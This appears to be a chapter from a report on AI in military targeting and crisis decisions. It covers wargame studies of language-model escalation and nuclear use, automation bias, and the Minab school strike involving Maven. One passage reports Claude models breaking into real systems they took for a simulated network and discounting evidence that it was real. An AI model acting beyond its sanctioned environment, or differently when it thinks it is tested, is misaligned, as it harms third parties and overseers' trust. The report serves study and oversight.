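All five tested models escalated at the start, even in a scenario that began without an attack. GPT-3.5's average score in that scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Part of the general tendency comes from the scoring scale, on which it takes two peace offers to cancel out one act of posturing. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the second stage of training launched them more often, in about 7% of its actions, and ended one of its justifications with "We have it! Let's use it."

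*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions showed what the researchers call "farcical harmony".

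The briefing in that study could include the President's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with those priorities in the briefing than without them. The instruction to protect lives may have outweighed the one about escalation. A staff officer who added the list to make the model more careful would have made it more likely to fire.

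Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that users can control much of this escalation. They repeated the first game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed only the settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to list ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and no country used nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

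The experiment shows that a careful user can get less escalatory output from a poor model with very little effort. But it covers one model and ten runs per setting, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. A country that surrendered at once would score very well. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a differently worded prompt could presumably increase it.

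### What newer models do

By 2025, researchers were testing language models on targeting decisions as well as on crises between states. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall concludes that when a headquarters picks a model, it is also picking a level of legal and moral risk.

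*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender.

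GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every rival. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the game's random "accidents" escalated to the maximum. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the imminent fall of a regime, so time pressure alone may not explain the change. Still, tests using only the open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look overly cautious.

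Some older weaknesses have largely gone. Payne's models formed distinct and often accurate views of their opponents, which the 2024 simulations, where even sociopaths behaved harmoniously, gave little reason to expect. According to Li and colleagues, the leading closed models mostly stayed within the law in their 136 scenarios, but the small models that could run on equipment in the field had violation rates close to 70%. Results also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models by storing each internal number in four bits, which saves memory but reduces precision. An army that tests a large model in a data centre therefore can't assume that a compressed one in a vehicle will do as well.

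Researchers disagree about whether having a model reason in writing before it answers helps. Li and colleagues found that it strongly reduced accidental breaches of the law. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models, including some built for reasoning, took catastrophic actions in simulations, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Both findings could be right. Written reasoning may help a model notice a rule it would otherwise have missed, but not help when the argument favours escalation. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

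### The same question five times

The best recent measurements of consistency come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by a team from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also supplies planning software to the Pentagon. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the state and the wording, then ran every version five times on each of eight models at a temperature of 1, producing about 380,000 answers.

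In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The table shows the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all five times, and the share on which it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others.

| Model | Same answer five times | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
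| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43% sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). In 53% of cases, all five answers were at the same level of escalation (none, conventional or nuclear). On 11% of questions, the answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option, which is harder to excuse. An officer who asks only once cannot know that another run would have produced a different recommendation.

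A lower temperature would probably make the answers more uniform, but it could also hide how close the alternatives were. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Jensen and colleagues suggest repeating each question and reporting how far the answers agree. A headquarters could do the same with a few more runs before relying on an important recommendation.

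Wording had less effect than in some other experiments. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one about a possible strategic nuclear strike, increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a larger effect in a game about Greenland's sovereignty, where framing the situation around coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. In some of those games, Mistral Large 3 chose coercive actions while citing legal norms in its explanations, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have found little to object to.

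In Jensen and colleagues' tests, changing the country the models advised affected their choices more than changing the wording did. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this difference a bias because it may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. When advising China, for instance, models often cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

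### From a simulated crisis to a headquarters

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the large 2026 experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' tests, as did every other model they tested. The first figure counts games and the second counts answers, and a game lasts many turns, any of which can include the one strike needed to count. The models also had different roles. Payne cast them as national leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness was part of the role. Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation to someone else, which is closer to what a military staff does.

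Even their test differs greatly from ordinary work in a headquarters. Real staff can ask for more information, consult an ally or attach conditions to an offer, but the test allowed none of these. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The test also had no human comparison group, so nobody knows whether five experts would have agreed with each other more often than five runs of a model.

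For these reasons, a commander can't use the games to estimate how often a model will recommend something disastrous. The games also don't measure the errors that are probably most common in targeting work, such as a wrong date or a missing clinic. A military product adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the model, and Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs its own tests.

Comparisons between models are more useful because every model answered the same questions. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. The differences also varied by subject. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it therefore probably changed the substance of the answers as well as their speed and style. Testing the new models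 on one type of question would not have shown how their answers differed on other types.

### Long tasks and mislabelled exercises

Errors can build up when a model works through many steps without a person checking each one. Suppose it has to find a building's record, match it to an intercepted call, estimate how many people are inside, choose a weapon and draft the order, with several smaller steps in between. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, this rises to 82%.

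Real chains can do better, because a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. They can also do worse, because once the model has written down a wrong occupancy figure, it reads that figure alongside the real records at the next step. In Drinkall's simulations, the models' average score for tolerated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The conflicts had also become more serious by then, so the rise may not be due to accumulated errors, but a test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed the increase.

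A model can also keep acting on a false assumption about its surroundings throughout a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models that were supposed to be attacking a simulated network broke into real systems, because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 discounted strong evidence that its surroundings were real. In re-runs, it stopped only when investigators gave it unambiguous evidence. In a later simulated replication, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

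This applies fairly directly to armed forces, which rehearse with the software they would use in war. Probasco's account of Maven's development, described in Section 1, is largely about exercises. Suppose a planning model's instructions describe an exercise, but someone has connected the model to live radar tracks or a real message system. An officer would expect the model to notice real call signs and stop. It might instead treat them as realistic details of the exercise and send an order.

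If a model acts more boldly when its instructions describe a simulation, its behaviour in exercises is also a poor guide to its behaviour in war. The same difficulty arises when models suspect they are being tested. Newer models seem to confuse exercises with real operations less often, but a rate of 30% in a replication is far too high for a system that can send orders. The network and access permissions therefore have to keep exercises separate from real weapons, even if the model confuses the two.

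## Do human reviewers catch the software's errors?

Human reviewers can stop an error only if they notice it. Armed forces that use AI in targeting usually point out that a person approves every strike, but that person may miss an error because they trust the software too much, or because nothing they can see would reveal it. Training and more time can help with misplaced trust, but not when a careful reviewer checks a database that wrongly lists a school as a barracks.

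### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it.

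Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight using instruments that showed every event correctly. Some students also had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to but missed a few. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

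In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw eight pictures, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave its own answer, and they could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

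The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% of the time in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, but some deference was reasonable because the participants were not trained analysts and their memories were unreliable. An analyst who can look at the picture for as long as necessary has better reason to stick to their own judgment.

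People can also distrust software too much and reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This can lead to deaths too, for example if a drone crew ignores an accurate warning that a shepherd has walked into the strike area.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for distrust of AI and for automation bias. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how the researchers described the AI system.

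The study compared different people at a single point in time, so it can't show what happens when one person learns more. But if learning has the same effect, a short introductory course could turn a sceptical soldier into an overconfident one. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Officers who have seen a system fail may well behave differently. Probasco, for instance, saw Maven's operators switch algorithms off when accuracy dropped (see Section 1).

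### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had very little time to decide, believed a missile was heading towards them, and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence later found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had the authority to hold fire but had almost no information apart from the software's classification.

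The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. The system was in the auto-fire mode described in Section 1, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

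A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen, and the crew on duty would have had little experience of one.

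### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of cursory human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* on a system called Lavender, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely Gaza residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correct.

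One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. That check can catch some errors, such as when a militant's wife now uses his phone, but not a man whom the software has confused with someone else or a male civil servant whose calls resemble a fighter's. If 10% of 37,000 labels were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and many of them would have passed the check.

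The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 10% and 20-second figures both come from anonymous testimony, and the military has not published records that would confirm or refute them.

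### What a quick review can achieve

Suppose, in an invented example based on the reported figures, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones and reject nothing else, so they approve 970 targets, of which 70 are wrong. At 20 seconds per target, the review takes about five and a half hours. Every approved target has a human approval on file, but the error rate has only fallen from 10% to about 7%.

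In general, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r))

where e is the share of nominations that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers catch, and r is the share of sound nominations that they reject by mistake. The table applies the formula to four kinds of reviewer. The catch rates are invented.

| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets rejected |
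|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the same faulty database | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Makes a 20-second check | 970 | 70 (7%) | 0 |
| Distrusts the software | 670 | 40 (6%) | 270 |
| Checks an independent source | 902 | 20 (2%) | 18 |

The distrustful reviewer catches twice as many errors as the quick one but also rejects 270 real targets, so the share of errors in the remaining list is hardly any lower. A commander who sees so many correct nominations rejected would probably press for a more lenient review.

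A reviewer who consults the same faulty database as the software won't catch the errors that come from it, however long the review takes. If the software nominated a building because a record wrongly lists it as a barracks, a reviewer who opens that record will see the same wrong listing. Two reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors would leave 49 out of 100, but if both rely on the faulty database, all 100 remain.

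An independent check takes longer. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 reviewers. Maven's reported pace of 80 targets an hour (see Section 1) leaves an officer 45 seconds per target. That is little time to look for a second source, though the figure may cover only one of several steps.

An army could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the target list, much as airports show baggage screeners artificial images of guns. It would have to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on the list.

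### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Saturday is the start of the Iranian school week, and the American broadcaster KTNV reported that the building was full of young children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that only a few children survived inside the school's prayer room.

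Reported deaths range from about 150 to about 180. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, KTNV reported 165 deaths. In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Much of the difference is therefore in the number of children killed.

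The intended target was apparently an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy base next door, which had once included the school. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 but a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. The same day, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school had been walled off since 2015. American databases still listed the site as military, although by 2018, Erfan writes, a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

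#### A note in the wrong system

In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. According to The New Arab, a source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that its findings never reached the database.

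The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Other targets in Iran may therefore have had similar problems.

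The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry. Senator Tim Kaine made the same complaint in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, writing that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Each new review made the entry look better supported, although the evidence behind it had not improved. An officer who saw a recent validation date would have had more confidence in the target than one who saw only the original entry's date.

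The imagery used was seven years old, according to *New York Times* reporting that The Decoder cites. That would date it to 2019, seven years before the strike, when the wall, the pitch and the playground were already there. If that age is right, the images showed enough to raise doubts, and their age alone does not explain the error. Catching it also required someone to check whether the building had changed.

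#### The last chances to catch it

The military had probably put the base on its target list long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that such a site is normally a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a closer comparison of satellite images by computer-vision software. Former officials did not know whether anyone had requested this at Minab.

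Target vetting, a further step that is optional under US doctrine, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. *The Decoder* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

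Senior officers also reportedly overrode software warnings about old data. According to Cohen, they bypassed alerts in important databases warning that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab reports that the alerts were in the platform staff use to develop targets.

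Erfan writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many of the targets came from existing lists, so officers did not necessarily have only 86 seconds to consider each one. But the order for a large assault came only in the last days of February, so the final reviews had to fit into a very short period. Maven cut the time staff needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes.

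Fewer people were also available to look specifically for civilians. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Bloomberg's investigation found that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such an official might well have asked about the playground. But one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

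Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he could barely find people for the jobs.

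### Were people or the software to blame?

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and was unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, namely those who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that the target's coordinates were based on outdated information.

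Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation drew on officials who had taken part in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan, they listed outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes of the strike on a school in Iran. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), also includes excessive trust in AI among the causes. Erfan openly campaigns against the Trump administration in his newsletter, and his headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is stronger than the findings he describes.

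The officials used "overreliance" to mean that some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. This is an error of omission, like that of the students who stopped watching their instruments because they had a computer aid. The staff could make this error without believing anything false that Maven displayed, by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the intelligence.

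The accounts from March and September are therefore compatible. People put the base on the list, failed to keep the entry up to date and didn't act on the analyst's note. Trust in the software may have weakened the last review that could have caught their mistake. Albergotti wrote in March that the speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong. That seems right about how the error originated, but it seems premature to have ruled out AI as a reason the error wasn't caught.

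Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the alerts about old data appeared on the platform where staff developed targets, it is unclear why some of them thought Maven had found nothing wrong. The alerts may have been in a different system. They may also have been general reminders to verify old entries, while staff expected Maven to detect the specific conflict between the entry and other evidence. Or perhaps commanders saw the alerts and the staff below them did not. The published accounts do not resolve this, though the full review might.

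Claude's role is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that the model does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school. The school's entry was already years old, so it could have been put on the list without a language model.

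Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first part is a fair description of who owned the database. But if Maven did not check for deficiencies and some users thought it did, they lacked an important fact about the product. A line on the screen saying that nobody had verified the record since a given date might have corrected the misunderstanding, if users had read it.

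### An inquiry without a published result

An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and these indicated American responsibility, according to Cohen. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

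Officials disagree about why. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage. That officer submitted findings in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

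Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school had stayed on the list. The investigation was still unpublished on 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarized another Bloomberg article. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

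The delay also affected later strikes. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the attack, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned. Officers planning new strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid similar errors.

### Would better-connected software have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare far more images and documents than a human staff can, and a simple internet search might have been enough to prevent it. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

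This has considerable merit. By 2026, the truth about the building was available in at least three places: the analyst's note, the satellite images and public listings. Comparing a list of coordinates with a map of schools does not require AI, and the check is independent because the people who make public maps do not copy them from a military database. In the table of reviewers above, this check would move a headquarters from the first row towards the last.

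Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, The Yeshiva World reports. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

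But Maven was already in use on 28 February, and it did not flag the school. Albergotti's argument is about software with better connections and different instructions, which nobody had tested at Minab. Public maps can also be incomplete or wrong. An enemy could register a barracks as a school, so a match should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal from the list.

Reviewers also have limited time to check warnings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 target records are old enough to trigger an alert, and an analyst needs an hour to verify each one, for a total of 600 hours. If only six of those records turn out to be wrong, 99% of the alerts will have revealed no error, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to bypass them all. Suppose a second program flags only the 20 targets that appear as schools, clinics or mosques on a public map. Checking those takes 20 hours, which five analysts could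 do in an afternoon.

Officers who overrode one set of warnings might still have heeded more specific ones. An alert that reads "a public map shows a school here" gives a specific reason to stop, while "this record is old" may apply to half the list. Even then, a commander would have to be willing to delay the strike.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. This is a sensible limit, since a program that rewrote official records could spread its own errors to every user. But someone then has to enter the correction, as someone should have done in 2019. Otherwise, the wrong record remains for the next user, who may be working with a different system.

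The Pentagon has also started to use AI for some of the work its civilian-protection staff used to do. According to The Intercept, the Civilian Protection Center developed a prototype assistant that analyses data on the civilian environment, and it reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official said that a related tool in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The 97% figure measures speed, not how many schools and clinics the assistant missed. Faster assessments could improve the review if they leave analysts more time to check the sources, but not if commanders use that time to approve more targets.

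### The September 2026 hearing

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that the software may work faster than people can verify its output. The Pentagon has responded to such criticism by saying that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike. The witnesses' concern can be valid even if commanders do decide on every strike, since commanders approved the strike on Minab.

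Shanahan had made a similar point in March, when he told Albergotti that people might rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review". He did as much as anyone to bring the technology into the US military, but he worries about what happens to the reviewer's job when software can produce targets faster than staff can investigate them. If a headquarters doubles its target nominations without adding reviewers, they have half as much time for each target.

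A rule that "a human must approve" needs more detail before anyone can tell whether it works. The reviewer needs enough time, at least one source that the software did not use, and the authority to reject a target without proving that it is civilian. The headquarters also has to find out afterwards which approvals were wrong, because otherwise it can't know how many errors its reviewers catch.

The US military has little capacity to check whether its reviewers catch the software's errors. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon abandoned work on a database for tracking civilian harm in 2025. In May 2026, Cooper said that he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran that reportedly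 harmed civilians. Some of those reports may be mistaken, and some of the deaths may have come from lawful strikes on correctly identified targets. But until someone investigates them, Central Command can't tell whether the changes to Maven have helped its reviewers catch more errors.

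## How much can testing show before a system is used?

Human reviewers miss errors, so armed forces try to find as many as they can before anyone relies on a system. Testing is good at finding frequent failures, but rare ones take far more testing to find. A good result can also be weak evidence of reliability if the system later changes or is used in different conditions.

### Who tests, and what each test can find

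The developer tests first, usually by scoring a model on examples held back from training. Each trial costs little, so a company can run hundreds of thousands of them. The company also knows better than anyone what the training data left out. But held-back examples often share the training data's gaps (see Section 2). The company wants a good score, too, and it may not have access to the secret data that the model will process (the next section covers who tests Claude on classified networks).

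An independent tester has less reason to want a good score and can bring new data. The TNO team in Section 2, for example, used videos that no model could have learned from. But outsiders may not know which weaknesses to test for. If the developer doesn't tell them that the training images included only a few radar trucks, they may never test the system on one.

Operational testing adds the people who will use the system. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Pentagon divides testing between contractors and the government. Both do developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design before production or deployment. Only the government does operational testing, which evaluates whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The government also does live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives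 attack and how much damage it does.

Some kinds of failure show up only in tests with real users. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Measuring the software's accuracy would not have exposed that misunderstanding. An exercise with a few outdated records planted in the target list might have, because testers could have seen whether anyone checked them. But exercises are slow and expensive, so they produce few trials.

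### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Each failure they see raises the number of trials required.

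| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. Software that fails on average once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 1% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

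Whether 30,000 trials are feasible depends on the task. If an expert needs ten minutes to establish the right answer for each case, 30,000 cases take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years for one person. No army will fire 30,000 missiles to test a guidance system. Simulation can fill part of the gap, but its results are only as good as the simulation. GAO reports that the US Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges and can run far more trials on them than on the ground, including in weather that doesn't occur on the day of a test.

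Large problems are much easier to find. Israeli staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's labels and found about 90% correct (see Section 4). If they checked 300 at random, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. That range is wide, between 2,600 and 5,200 mislabeled people on a list of 37,000, but a few days' work was enough to show that errors were common.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 300 test images come from ten flights, and the light and camera angle on each flight make the software get either every image right or every image wrong. The testers then effectively have only ten trials. If all ten go well, the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%.

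The bound also doesn't cover conditions unlike those of the trials, so distribution shift (see Section 2) can make a sound test misleading. If software passes 300 trials in clear weather but fails 30% of the time in snow, and a tenth of its work is in snow, its overall failure rate could be almost 4%. Testing every combination of five kinds of weather, four sensors and three types of terrain would take 18,000 clean trials, at 300 for each of the 60 combinations. Testers often use fewer combinations, chosen so that every pairing, such as snow with a particular sensor, appears at least once. Twenty combinations are enough for this example, but the tests might miss a failure that occurs only with a particular mix of weather, sensor and terrain.

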